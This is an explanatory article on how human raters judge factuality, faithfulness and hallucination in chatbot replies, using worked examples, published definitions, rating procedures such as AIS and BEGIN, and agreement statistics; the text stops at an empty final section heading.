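# Factuality, faithfulness and hallucination in human ratings of chatbot replies

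## What does a rater compare a chatbot's reply with?

Chatbots are programs that answer people in ordinary written language. Most now run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce similar text. Their replies tend to read smoothly whether or not they are right, so researchers and companies ask people, called raters, to check them. Raters may be online workers paid by the task, specialists or the researchers themselves. Developers use the ratings to compare systems and train new ones, and researchers use them to test whether a cheaper automatic score could do the same job.

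Raters often compare a reply with facts about the world to judge whether it is true, a property called factuality. In other cases, they compare it with a source, meaning a particular text the reply should be based on, such as a document the user uploaded, a web page the chatbot retrieved, or the earlier turns of the conversation. A reply that keeps to its source is faithful, even if the source is wrong. Attribution, a narrower related property, is whether the page a reply cites supports the claim attached to it. Researchers have used "hallucination" for failures of either factuality or faithfulness, and still disagree about what the word should cover.

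### One museum, two dates

Suppose a town museum's leaflet gives 1974 as the year the museum opened, but the correct year, given in the town records, is 1976. The leaflet also leaves out that entry is free on Sundays. A user asks about the museum's opening, and the chatbot has the leaflet as its source.

| Reply | Checked against the leaflet | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|
| "1974" | Faithful | False |
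| "1976" | Unfaithful: contradicts the leaflet | True |
| "1974, and entry is free on Sundays" | The date is faithful; free entry is an unsupported addition | The date is false; free entry is true |
| "1981" | Unfaithful: contradicts the leaflet | False |

Judged strictly and as a whole, the reply about Sundays fails both checks, because the date is false and the leaflet does not mention free entry. But the date matches the leaflet, and the statement about free entry is true, so each half passes one check. This is why many rating schemes work with claims. A claim is one statement in a reply that a rater can check on its own.

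The source may support a claim, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the claim is an unsupported addition. Many papers call a contradicting claim an "intrinsic" hallucination and an unsupported addition an "extrinsic" one. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied these terms to machine-written summaries of news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from dialogue, where the source is a database entry that lists the Pickwick Hotel with a moderate price range. A reply that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the entry, while a reply that places it in San Diego adds a claim that the entry neither supports nor contradicts.

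None of these relations shows whether a claim is true; "1976" contradicts the leaflet but is correct. How often additions are true depends a good deal on who wrote them. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist and one from each of four summarizing programs. Three raters read each summary with its article. All three marked at least one word as an unsupported addition in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries, about the same rate as for the programs (63.3% to 71.5%). The researchers presumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true. Of the programs' summaries with additions, all three raters accepted only about 3% to 10% as true, depending on the program. A rater who treated every unsupported addition as an error would have been mostly right about those programs and, presumably, mostly wrong about the journalists. The programs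 are several generations old, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots.

Faithfulness and factuality also differ in how they treat claims that can't be checked. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) defines both for scoring dialogue replies. A highly faithful reply contains nothing that contradicts the given knowledge or that a reader cannot verify from it. A highly factual reply only has to avoid conflict with established world knowledge. Under these definitions, "the first visitor was a baker" makes the museum reply less faithful but not less factual, because no record confirms or contradicts it.

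Ji and colleagues point out that some authors use "factual" to mean "in agreement with the source", which makes factuality the same thing as faithfulness. Here "factual" means "in agreement with the world", the sense that Ji and colleagues adopt from Maynez and colleagues.

### The user's question picks the yardstick

The right answer is 1974 if the user asks "What year is in the leaflet?", but 1976 if the user asks "When did the museum open?" In reply to the first question, "1974" is short for "the leaflet has 1974", which is both true and faithful to the leaflet. Factuality and faithfulness conflict only when the reply states the opening date as fact, rather than reporting what the leaflet says. The most useful reply is probably "1974 according to the leaflet, but 1976 according to the town records", and everything in it is true. However, a strict faithfulness rater who has only the leaflet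 would still have to mark the second half as an unsupported addition.

It is harder to decide what to compare the reply with when the user supplies the leaflet and then asks, without further instructions, when the museum opened. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, someone asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. They expect a researcher who works on summaries to call this a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage, and a researcher who works on general question answering to accept it. They propose that evaluators state a "conflict policy" for every evaluation, a rule for which source of information takes precedence when two conflict.

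The rule matters because published schemes differ. In one of Liu and colleagues' worked examples, a chatbot answers from retrieved documents, and the policy ranks those documents above everything else. If the leaflet were the retrieved document, "1976" would be an error. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025), raters also judged answers built on retrieved documents, but they labelled faithfulness and correctness separately, so "1976" would be unfaithful and correct. Even Maynez and colleagues, who did most to separate the two ideas, ranked the document above the facts in their check for truth, where a summary that contradicted the article counted as not factual. That does little harm when the article is sound BBC reporting, but with a misprinted leaflet, the true date would be marked both unfaithful and not factual.

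Labeling faithfulness and correctness separately hints at where an error came from. In Ma and colleagues' account, a faithful but incorrect sentence suggests that the document is wrong or outdated. An unfaithful but correct sentence can arise when the document is misleading, and a sentence that is neither faithful nor correct may be a fabrication or a misreading. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same four combinations with a news passage that gives the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988".

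Real cases don't always fit the grid neatly. Ma and colleagues open with the question of when George Orwell wrote the novel *1984*. The document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the answer is that Orwell wrote it in 1949, although the true year is 1948. They blame the error on relying too much on a correct but misleading document. But the document contains nothing about when Orwell wrote the book, so a rater who reads it literally could just as well call the answer unfaithful. The verdict depends on how much a rater may infer from the source, so the instructions have to specify this in advance.

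### The forms a rating takes

The simplest rating is a yes/no label, such as faithful or not, or true or not. A rater can apply it to a whole reply or to each sentence. For whole texts the usual rule is strict, and one unsupported sentence makes the text unfaithful. Raters do not seem to follow this rule very closely. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) took four collections of summaries in which each summary had a single human label, and had five language models label every sentence separately. They then combined the sentence labels in two ways, by the strict rule and by averaging, and compared the results with the human labels. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the strict rule gives 0 and the average gives 0.67. The human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict rule for all five models on two of the collections, and for three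 of the five on the other two. In the largest collection, with 20,000 summaries, the correlations for the most accurate model were 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the strict rule.

Those sentence labels came from models, so the result might only reflect the models' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person reread sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that human raters had labelled "faithful". The person agreed that 50% to 89% of them were unfaithful, depending on the collection, though each sample had only 10 to 28 sentences. So a "faithful" label on a long text often seems to mean "mostly faithful". A rater who uses the label this way might well pass the reply about free Sundays.

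Labelling each sentence avoids the problem but takes far more work. Ma and colleagues collected labels for 93,322 sentences in 8,648 answers to search-engine queries. One group of raters compared each sentence with the documents. A separate rater then saw that label, looked things up where necessary, decided whether the sentence was correct and wrote a short reason.

A scale lets raters record degrees of faithfulness. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) reports faithfulness scores from 1 to 5 for texts that language models wrote from structured data, some of it deliberately altered to be false. A text could earn a 5 by repeating a falsehood accurately, and the average score from an automatic judge (a language model in the rater's place) was only 0.049 points lower for the altered data than for the true data. But a scale doesn't show the reason for a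 middling score, since a 3 may stand for one serious error or several trivial ones.

Raters can also choose between two replies. Such a choice, or a single score for overall quality, is a preference rating. Ma and colleagues used an automatic judge to choose the more useful reply in each pair, and showed it each pair in both orders because language models sometimes favor whichever answer comes first. On 94 difficult queries, their best system won 43 comparisons, lost 20 and tied 31. Choices are quick to collect but provide little information about either yardstick. If a rater prefers "1974, and entry is free on Sundays" to "1976", the record doesn't show whether the reason was trust in the leaflet, the useful extra fact or just the reply's length.

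The most detailed form is the marked span, where the rater highlights the words that fail the check. Spans make the difference between faithfulness and factuality easy to see. In the reply about Sundays, a rater who checks faithfulness highlights "entry is free on Sundays", while a rater who checks factuality highlights "1974". Maynez and colleagues used spans for faithfulness and had raters mark whether each one contradicted the source or added to it. Raters rarely highlight exactly the same words, so a study also needs a rule for merging their marks. Mu-SHROOM was a public competition on finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a competitor's paper, a span became a "soft" label if at least one rater marked it and a "hard" label if more than half did.

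### Who the raters are, and how far they agree

Raters differ widely in preparation. Maynez and colleagues used fluent English speakers who first went through two pilot rounds. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual test set, two native speakers with at least a bachelor's degree labeled the material in each language after a training session and settled their disagreements by discussion. By contrast, Warren, Eser and colleagues, in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), asked 5,151 ordinary users how accurate a chatbot's answers seemed. The sources raters may consult matter at least as much as who the raters are. The leaflet is enough for judging faithfulness, but somebody has to find the town records to judge factuality, so Maynez and colleagues let their raters use Wikipedia and Google for that part.

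Studies usually have at least two people label some of the same items and report how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who labeled at random would agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose two raters label 100 replies as faithful or unfaithful, each calls 50 faithful, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, added together, or 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.808 between two raters on 300 answers, and *Halluverse-M^3* reports an average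 of 0.83.

Fleiss's kappa applies the same correction to groups of more than two raters. Maynez and colleagues report it as 0.67 to 0.73 for faithfulness and 0.88 to 0.91 for truth. The higher values for truth do not establish that truth is easier to judge, because the faithfulness task had three possible labels for every word and the truth task had two for a whole summary. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, caution that kappa depends so heavily on the makeup of the data that it allows only broad comparisons between studies. They also distinguish reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is whether the ratings capture the intended property. Two raters who have read only the leaflet will both label "1974" as true, and an agreement statistic will not detect their mistake.

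Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare, as errors often are. In Ma and colleagues' data, for example, 86.86% of the sentences were correct. If each rater in the example above instead calls 95 of the 100 replies faithful, and they again agree on 90, chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa drops to about −0.05. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to rare labels, and here it is 0.89. Geijer and colleagues describe the low kappa as a paradox, but in this example it reflects a real disagreement about which replies are unfaithful. Each rater flagged five, and they never flagged the same one, so all 90 agreements are on faithful replies. If the rating was meant to find the bad replies, kappa is more informative than AC1, and a count of how often both raters flagged the same reply would be clearer than either.

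## Is hallucination a separate property or a name for failing on the other two?

Ji and colleagues trace the first technical use of "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was a positive term for adding detail to sharpen a blurred picture or fill a gap in it. Researchers on image captioning later used the word for objects that a caption mentioned but the picture did not contain, and its meaning in text generation is similar. In psychology, a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. Ji and colleagues find the comparison apt because invented text also reads as if it were based on something real.

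Others dislike the comparison. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a scale for rating how reliable a chatbot seems to its users, cites the objection that a language model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive. This objection to the word "hallucination" does not settle which replies the word should cover.

### From unfaithful text to untrue text

Maynez and colleagues count claims that contradict the source document, and additions it does not support, as hallucinations, whether or not they are true. They use the term "factual hallucination" for correct information that is missing from the document. For example, one program correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues did not object to such additions if they improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. *Hallucinated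 but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) used separate labels for factual and non-factual hallucinations.

Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as the antonym of hallucination. Under this definition hallucination is not a separate property, and a study that rates it is rating faithfulness under another name. The definition is strict for conversation. In one of their examples, a chatbot has a note listing four leading tennis players and replies that it likes Djokovic, who has been in the world's top ten. The ranking is not in the note, so the reply counts as an unsupported addition, though few users would mind. Ji and colleagues accept that researchers tolerate more hallucination in dialogue than in summaries, because a chatbot should also be engaging.

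The equation is hard to apply when a chatbot answers from its training, with no document at all. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argued that the old categories no longer fit, since language models take on open-ended tasks and their hallucinations are mostly factual errors. They turned the word into an umbrella with two branches:

- Factuality hallucinations contradict known facts, as when a reply credits Edison with the telephone, or make claims that nobody can verify, such as that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger".
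- Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, from the context or from the reply's own logic. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that it is Paris, the reply is true but still belongs here.

Using "hallucination" for failures of either factuality or faithfulness is close to everyday usage, but it makes a single hallucination rate hard to interpret. A model that hallucinates in 10% of its replies might be getting facts wrong or ignoring instructions, and the two faults need different fixes.

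### Definitions that look behind the reply

In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues wanted to undo this widening. (Ziwei Ji was also first author of the 2022 survey.) They hold that factuality needs an outside authority on what is true, whereas hallucination is inconsistency with the model's input or training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes a similar distinction to Augenstein and colleagues (2024).

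Two examples about the Olympics show how hallucination differs from factual error. In the first, a model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, although Paris has hosted them since. The answer is false, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

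Bang and colleagues redefine "extrinsic hallucination" as content inconsistent with the model's training data. Raters cannot read that data, so the researchers draw some questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most developers train on it, and ask others about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. An "extrinsic" rate in a recent paper may therefore measure something quite different from the additions that Maynez and colleagues counted.

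Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, look further inside the model, although their basic definition is the plainest of all. A hallucination is a factually incorrect output, which in practice means any answer that differs from the reference answer, the short answer stored in the test set. What the model knew and how certain it was serve to sort the hallucinations afterwards:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
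|---|---|---|
| Model has the right answer stored | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To test what a model knew, they asked it the plain question repeatedly. If it consistently failed, they classed it as lacking the knowledge. If it consistently succeeded, they tried other prompts with the same meaning and classed any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. They then checked this sorting by "steering", or altering the model's internal activity to push it toward correct answers, which should work only if the model contains the right answer. Steering reduced errors despite knowledge by up to 22%, and the other errors by less than 8%. Confident errors despite knowledge occurred at rates of 9% to 43%, but the three models were small and are now well out of date.

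A narrower definition counts only falsehoods stated with confidence. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) used it for human ratings of 17 models' answers to 827 questions in Arabic. Hallucinations are therefore a subset of errors. Raters mark "I don't know" and wrong answers that express doubt as no hallucination, but a wrong answer introduced by a phrase like "many people believe" counts as a factual hallucination. That is debatable, since a sentence about what many people believe can be true even if the belief is false.

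Factual hallucinations ranged from 25.15% of answers for GPT-5 to 85.01% for Noon, a small Arabic model. Faithfulness hallucinations, which here meant misreading the question, ranged from 0.73% to 13.30%. The rates are high partly because Alansari and Luqman discarded candidate questions that two or fewer models got wrong, then wrote 500 more like the ones they kept.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also argue for restricting "hallucination" to confident errors, because a confident falsehood, unlike a hedged one, doesn't warn readers to check. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. When they surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

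### Seven hard cases

The table below uses the museum leaflet from earlier, which gives the wrong opening year (1974) and doesn't mention free Sundays, to compare five definitions of hallucination. The columns follow the definitions of Ji, Huang, Bang, Simhi, and Alansari and Luqman, in that order. The verdicts are based on the wording of each definition because the works discuss only some of these cases.

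| Reply | Unfaithful | Unfaithful or false | At odds with input or training data | False | False and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True addition: "Entry is free on Sundays" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Repeated falsehood: "1974" | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky guess, with no leaflet: "1976" | No source to check | No | Yes, if the training data lack the date | No | No |
| Hedged falsehood: "I'm not sure, maybe 1981" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
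| Refusal: "I don't know" | No | Probably not | No | Yes, read literally | No |
| Ghost story about the museum, at the user's request | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | Unclear | No reference answer | Not covered |
| Opinion, with no leaflet: "It's a charming museum" | No source to check | Unclear | No, if the training data support it | No reference answer | Unclear |

No reply gets the same verdict in every column. The true addition is hard to classify even under the definitions that should settle it. Huang and colleagues count content that diverges from the context as hallucination, but it is unclear whether a harmless extra fact diverges from a leaflet. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the claim that entry is free may agree with the training data, but the part about inputs also covers claims that the input does not support. Some later schemes give such cases their own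 label, such as "benign" in FaithBench, a test set of summaries.

The lucky guess is a hallucination only under Bang and colleagues' definition, and only someone who knew the training data could show that it is one. A rater who checks 1976 against the town records will find that it is right. But the chatbot has still presented a guess to the user as knowledge, and its next guess may be wrong.

Two of the definitions have a practical weakness in how they treat refusals. If any answer that differs from the reference answer is a hallucination, "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer such as "1981", so a model does better by guessing. Alansari and Luqman's rule instead encourages refusing, since a model that declined all 827 questions would have a hallucination rate of zero. Bang and colleagues accept that refusing prevents hallucination without adding any knowledge. A hallucination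 rate that exempts refusals therefore means little unless the number of refusals is reported with it.

Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended writing "requires the model to hallucinate", so applying the term literally to a ghost story is useless. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, tried to separate invention that the prompt permits from invention that it doesn't. They gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks, such as writing a story that respects a sheet of facts or improvising a repair with a fixed set of tools. Two people rated the outputs for imagination and hallucination, making 13,280 judgments in all. The raters accepted roughly a fifth of the unsupported content as permitted by the task. This share barely varied across ten kinds of hallucination (18.7% to 22.8%), so no kind stood out as more acceptable than the rest. The tasks had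 strict rules, though, and raters might well permit more in a free-form story.

Tang and colleagues also seem to overstate their findings when they conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination. Their evidence is that models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other, but the correlation was −0.41 in their automatic scores and only −0.14 in the human ratings, and it shrank to −0.09 when they controlled for a measure of general capability. The more useful lesson for rating is that "unsupported" and "unwanted" are separate judgments, and that a rater needs the user's request to make the second.

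Liu and colleagues define hallucination as an inaccurate model of a world, and they handle fiction by letting the evaluator choose which world a reply should describe. For the ghost story, that world is the story itself, so including a ghost doesn't count as hallucination, but changing the ghost's name halfway through does.

Opinions are harder, because there may be no fact to get wrong. In one reply that Alansari and Luqman discuss, a model asked what opinion it had changed its mind about claimed to have once thought that success depended only on hard work, until it came to appreciate luck and connections. They propose the term "anthropomorphism hallucination" for invented human traits, but add that such a reply can make a conversation more natural. A strict rater would mark the anecdote as false, but one who sees it as small talk might not mark it.

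### Trouble with a three-fact restaurant

The definitions disagree on much simpler material too, as van Deemter showed in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024). He took an input with three facts: x is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its prices are low. Ji and colleagues' categories put "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which adds a detail, in the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant", which adds the same detail and drops two of the facts. An older scheme by Dušek and Kasner separates those two sentences, but it puts "x is a veggie restaurant" in the same class as "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts the input.

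Van Deemter's remedy is to check for logical consequence in both directions. One statement is a logical consequence of another if it must be true whenever the other is.

| Output | Follows from the input? | Input follows from it? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An affordable Italian restaurant" | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
| "An Italian restaurant" | Yes | No | Too weak |
| "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | No | Yes | Too strong |
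| "A veggie restaurant" | No | No | Independent of the input |
| "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" | No | No | Contradicts the input |

This separates all five outputs and covers omissions, which hallucination ratings usually ignore. But it doesn't check outputs against the real world, so it is a more exact account of faithfulness rather than a third property.

The logical test also depends on sentences having sharp, literal meanings. If the input gives a temperature above 22°C, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows. A forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" looks like an addition to a rater who reads it literally. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues found claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". They encouraged raters to accept these because they would be hard to prove false in court. Van Deemter acknowledges that this replaces the question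 of whether the output follows from the input with the question of whether it is true. The test also needs an input that the output is meant to express, and in open-ended chat it is hard to identify one.

Even a sound yes/no test would count every failure equally. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a medical consultation summary. Wrongly recording that the patient was vomiting could affect treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not.

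This disagreement seems to affect actual ratings considerably. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the output with its source. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, 11 left the basis of comparison unclear and five gave no definition. One definition assigned a score of 1 to any text containing something incorrect and added that "gibberish also gets this". Nearly half of the evaluations (31) concerned summaries and only six concerned dialogue, which partly explains the preference for faithfulness. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that every study specify what it compares the text with, whether it counts unverifiable claims as errors or only contradicted ones, and how many types of error it distinguishes. If an older study specifies none of this, its "hallucination rate" most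 likely measures faithfulness, but this is a guess.

### Can anyone see how a reply came about?

There is a simple argument that raters can't judge hallucination as a third property. Suppose two models reply "1976" to the same question, given the same source or no source. The replies are equally true and equally faithful. If one is a hallucination and the other is not, the difference must lie in how the models produced them. Perhaps one retrieved the date from its training and the other guessed. A rater sees only "1976" both times, so either hallucination reduces to failures of faithfulness and factuality, or it depends on a process the rater cannot observe.

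Expressed confidence partly solves this problem, because raters can see the difference between "1981" and "maybe 1981". A rater who applies the *HalluScore* rules therefore uses information beyond truth and faithfulness. However, these rules make a hallucination a falsehood stated in a confident tone, and a study could just as well record the falsehood and the tone separately. Tone also reveals little about the process behind a reply because, as Simhi and colleagues note, models' own reports of their certainty are often unreliable.

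A better reply is that asking again can reveal traces of the process. Kim and colleagues take a question that a model got wrong and ask it again, varying the wording, the instructions and the settings for how randomly the model picks its words. None of the variants contains a hint. If any variant gets the right answer, the knowledge was accessible, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah. If every variant gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a "confabulation". If none gets the right answer but at least one gets a reply that expresses doubt, they label the case uncertainty and do not count it as hallucination.

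The labels are fairly stable. With about ten rewordings, they agreed with the labels from a full set of 30 at a kappa of around 0.8. More importantly, they seem to distinguish errors that look alike but are really different. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, the methods for correcting hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Some of that gap follows from the definition of a semantic illusion as an error that some rewording corrects. This objection applies less to the steering results in *HACK*, which come from intervening inside the model and support the same distinction.

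So the process is at least partly observable, but the test labels how a model handles a question across different wordings, which can conflict with what a rater sees in a single reply. Under Kim and colleagues' formal rule, an answer of "1981" stated without doubt is not a hallucination if the model never gets the year right but admits doubt in response to another wording. An initial "I don't know" counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, if another wording produces the correct answer, "1976". The label also depends on how many wordings the researcher tries, because further rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The share of confabulations is therefore only an upper limit on what the model cannot retrieve.

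So for someone who rates one reply at a time, "hallucination" adds nothing to separate labels for faithfulness, truth and expressed confidence. It can be a distinct property for a researcher who can question the model again. But Kim and colleagues' test stops as soon as the first answer is correct, so it misses the case that best supports a third property, a lucky guess such as "1976". Researchers could also re-ask after correct answers, and a guess would probably change.

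## How do raters judge whether a reply is faithful to a document?

A rater who has the document can judge faithfulness from a single reply. The rater must work out what the reply claims and then check whether the document supports it. In Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a rating procedure from Google, raters answer these as separate questions. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call what AIS measures attribution, but in their trials they matched each reply to a source document in advance, so the ratings measure faithfulness.

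### Meaning first, then support

The rater first reads the conversation and the reply without the document, and answers the question "Is all of the information relayed by the system response interpretable to you?" Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". The reply is unclear on its own, but in the conversation it means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues call a self-contained paraphrase like this an "explicature". If the reply were "it was 25", the rater would mark it as unclear and stop there.

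Otherwise, the rater sees the document and decides whether it fully supports everything in the reply. To do this, the rater puts "according to the document" before a paraphrase of the reply and asks whether the result is accurate. For example, a document that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports a reply that gives his age when the album came out, because the rater may calculate it.

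The formal definition has four conditions. A sentence *s* in a conversation *c* is attributable if:

1. the system supplies a source *P* along with *s*;
2. *s* has a clear meaning in *c*;
3. that meaning can be written as a standalone statement *e*;
4. an ordinary reader would accept "According to *P*, *e*", with whatever level of confidence the evaluator has chosen.

The order of the steps matters because people try to make sense of what they read. Raters who can see the document can use it to fill gaps in a vague reply and then judge that the document supports the reply. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the document was crucial for keeping raters strict about meaning.

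The second step is also strict. In one training example, the document gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and the reply "late 1904" fails because of the word "late". But raters are told to ignore whether the document is correct, so "1974" would pass in the example of the museum with the misprinted leaflet. They also ignore whether the reply answers the question. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one system listed its leading bands, and the reply passed.

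Five people rated each reply, and the majority decided. The researchers excluded replies that most raters found unclear before calculating the share with full support, which can make a bad system look better than it is. In a test on conversational questions, raters understood only 43% of the replies from a small model with no training for the task, but they judged 82.6% of those to be supported. After training, the same model's figures were 99% and 87.9%. The support rates are similar, but only about 36% of the untrained model's replies passed both steps, compared with 87% of the trained model's. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) instead requires at least two of three raters to vote "yes" on support. Read literally, this rule counts an answer that nobody understands as unsupported rather than excluding it.

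The raters were nine full-time workers in Hyderabad with no background in linguistics. They wrote out their reasons during a pilot round, and the researchers revised the instructions to address common mistakes. On two sets of conversations, the workers' agreement about support was 0.76 and 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that works like kappa. Their agreement with two of the researchers, who rated 50 of the replies themselves, was lower, at 0.54. Many of the disagreements concerned names. One reply was about a fund that John Mayer set up, and the supporting sentence in the document used only his surname, although his full name appeared later. The workers accepted the reply as supported, but the researchers did not, because the wording left some doubt about whether it was the same person. So the workers agreed with one another partly because they shared a more lenient standard.

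### From two questions to three labels

Earlier in 2021, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues had asked raters the questions in a different order in *Neural Path Hunter*. Their source was a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl". Raters first decided whether a reply was hallucinated with respect to the given facts. If it was, they marked whether it contradicted the facts, added unsupported information or did both. If it wasn't, they labeled it faithful or generic (for example, "I don't know about that"). They then judged every reply for coherence with the conversation and for grammar.

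This order gives more detail about failures than AIS does. Three people rated each of 1,500 replies from GPT-2, an early language model, and agreed fairly well (alpha 0.72). Unsupported additions were the only failure in 17.7% to 28.3% of the replies, depending on how randomly the model picked its words, and contradictions were the only failure in 2% to 7%. In a typical failure, the model credited Roald Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*.

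*RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same questions, without the generic option. It describes a conversation about the actor Judy Davis in which the only fact supplied was that she starred in *The Ref*. The human-written reply added, correctly, that she was in *My Brilliant Career*. An earlier system falsely put her in *The Referendum* and *The Golden Compass*. Both replies add claims that the supplied fact doesn't support, so the reported rise in faithful replies, from 72.67% with the earlier system to 81.67% with the new one, does not show how many fewer false claims the new system made.

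BEGIN, a collection of 12,288 rated replies, reduced the procedure to one choice. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, gave raters a document, the previous turn and a reply, and asked for one of three labels:

- **Fully attributable:** the document supports all the information in the reply.
- **Not attributable:** the reply contains at least some information that the document cannot verify, including personal stories and opinions.
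- **Generic:** the reply is too bland to convey anything new.

The generic label exists because a chatbot that admits ignorance does less harm than one that makes something up. AIS raters judging "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic" would have little to compare with the document, and a plain yes/no label would group the reply with either the well-supported answers or the made-up ones.

Dziri and colleagues didn't ask raters whether they understood each reply because, they report, AIS raters had understood more than 90% of conversational replies. That holds for most systems in one of the two AIS conversation tests, but in the other the share ranged from 43% to 99% across systems. Leaving out the question therefore seems safe for fluent systems, as nearly all now are, though a fluent reply can still contain an unclear "it" or "they".

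They also tried to divide the "not attributable" replies into unsupported, contradicting and off-topic ones, but gave up after a pilot because the boundaries were too hard to define. The raters for *Neural Path Hunter* had made a similar split, perhaps because a short list of facts leaves less room for interpretation than a passage of prose. With three raters per reply, agreement on the three broad labels reached an alpha of 0.7. About 70% of the replies were not attributable, 23.5% were fully attributable and 6.4% were generic. These rates are out of date because the systems were small models from around 2020, but the labels are still useful.

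### Faithfulness as logical consequence

FaithDial, a set of conversations rewritten to be faithful, comes with a formal definition. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, take a reply *u* and the set of facts *K* available at that point in the conversation. The reply is faithful if and only if

there is a non-empty subset Γ of *K* such that Γ ⊨ *u*.

The symbol ⊨ stands for logical consequence, as in van Deemter's test, so if all the facts in Γ are true, the reply must be true too. A reply may rest on one fact or several, and need not use them all. If *K* contains the leaflet's statement that the museum opened in 1974, then the reply "1974" is faithful, but "1974, and entry is free on Sundays" is not, because the museum could have opened in 1974 and still charged every day.

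Taken literally, the definition counts some odd replies as faithful. "The museum either opened in 1974 or it didn't" is faithful because it follows from any facts, although a BEGIN rater would call it generic. Documents that contradict themselves cause a bigger problem. If one page of the leaflet gave 1974 and another gave 1976, no situation could make both true, so every reply would count as faithful, including "1981". Raters wouldn't apply the definition that way, but some documents in rating studies do contradict themselves.

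The rewritten conversations don't quite fit the definition either. In one, a user asks whether the chatbot surfs, and the available fact is a description of surfing. The original reply was "I absolutely love to surf". The faithful version says that a virtual bot can't surf, then gives the description. Nothing in the description implies that the speaker is a bot, so that addition is unsupported, though true and sensible. The working standard seems to be that a chatbot may state facts about itself but must take everything else from the source.

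### People do not stick to the document

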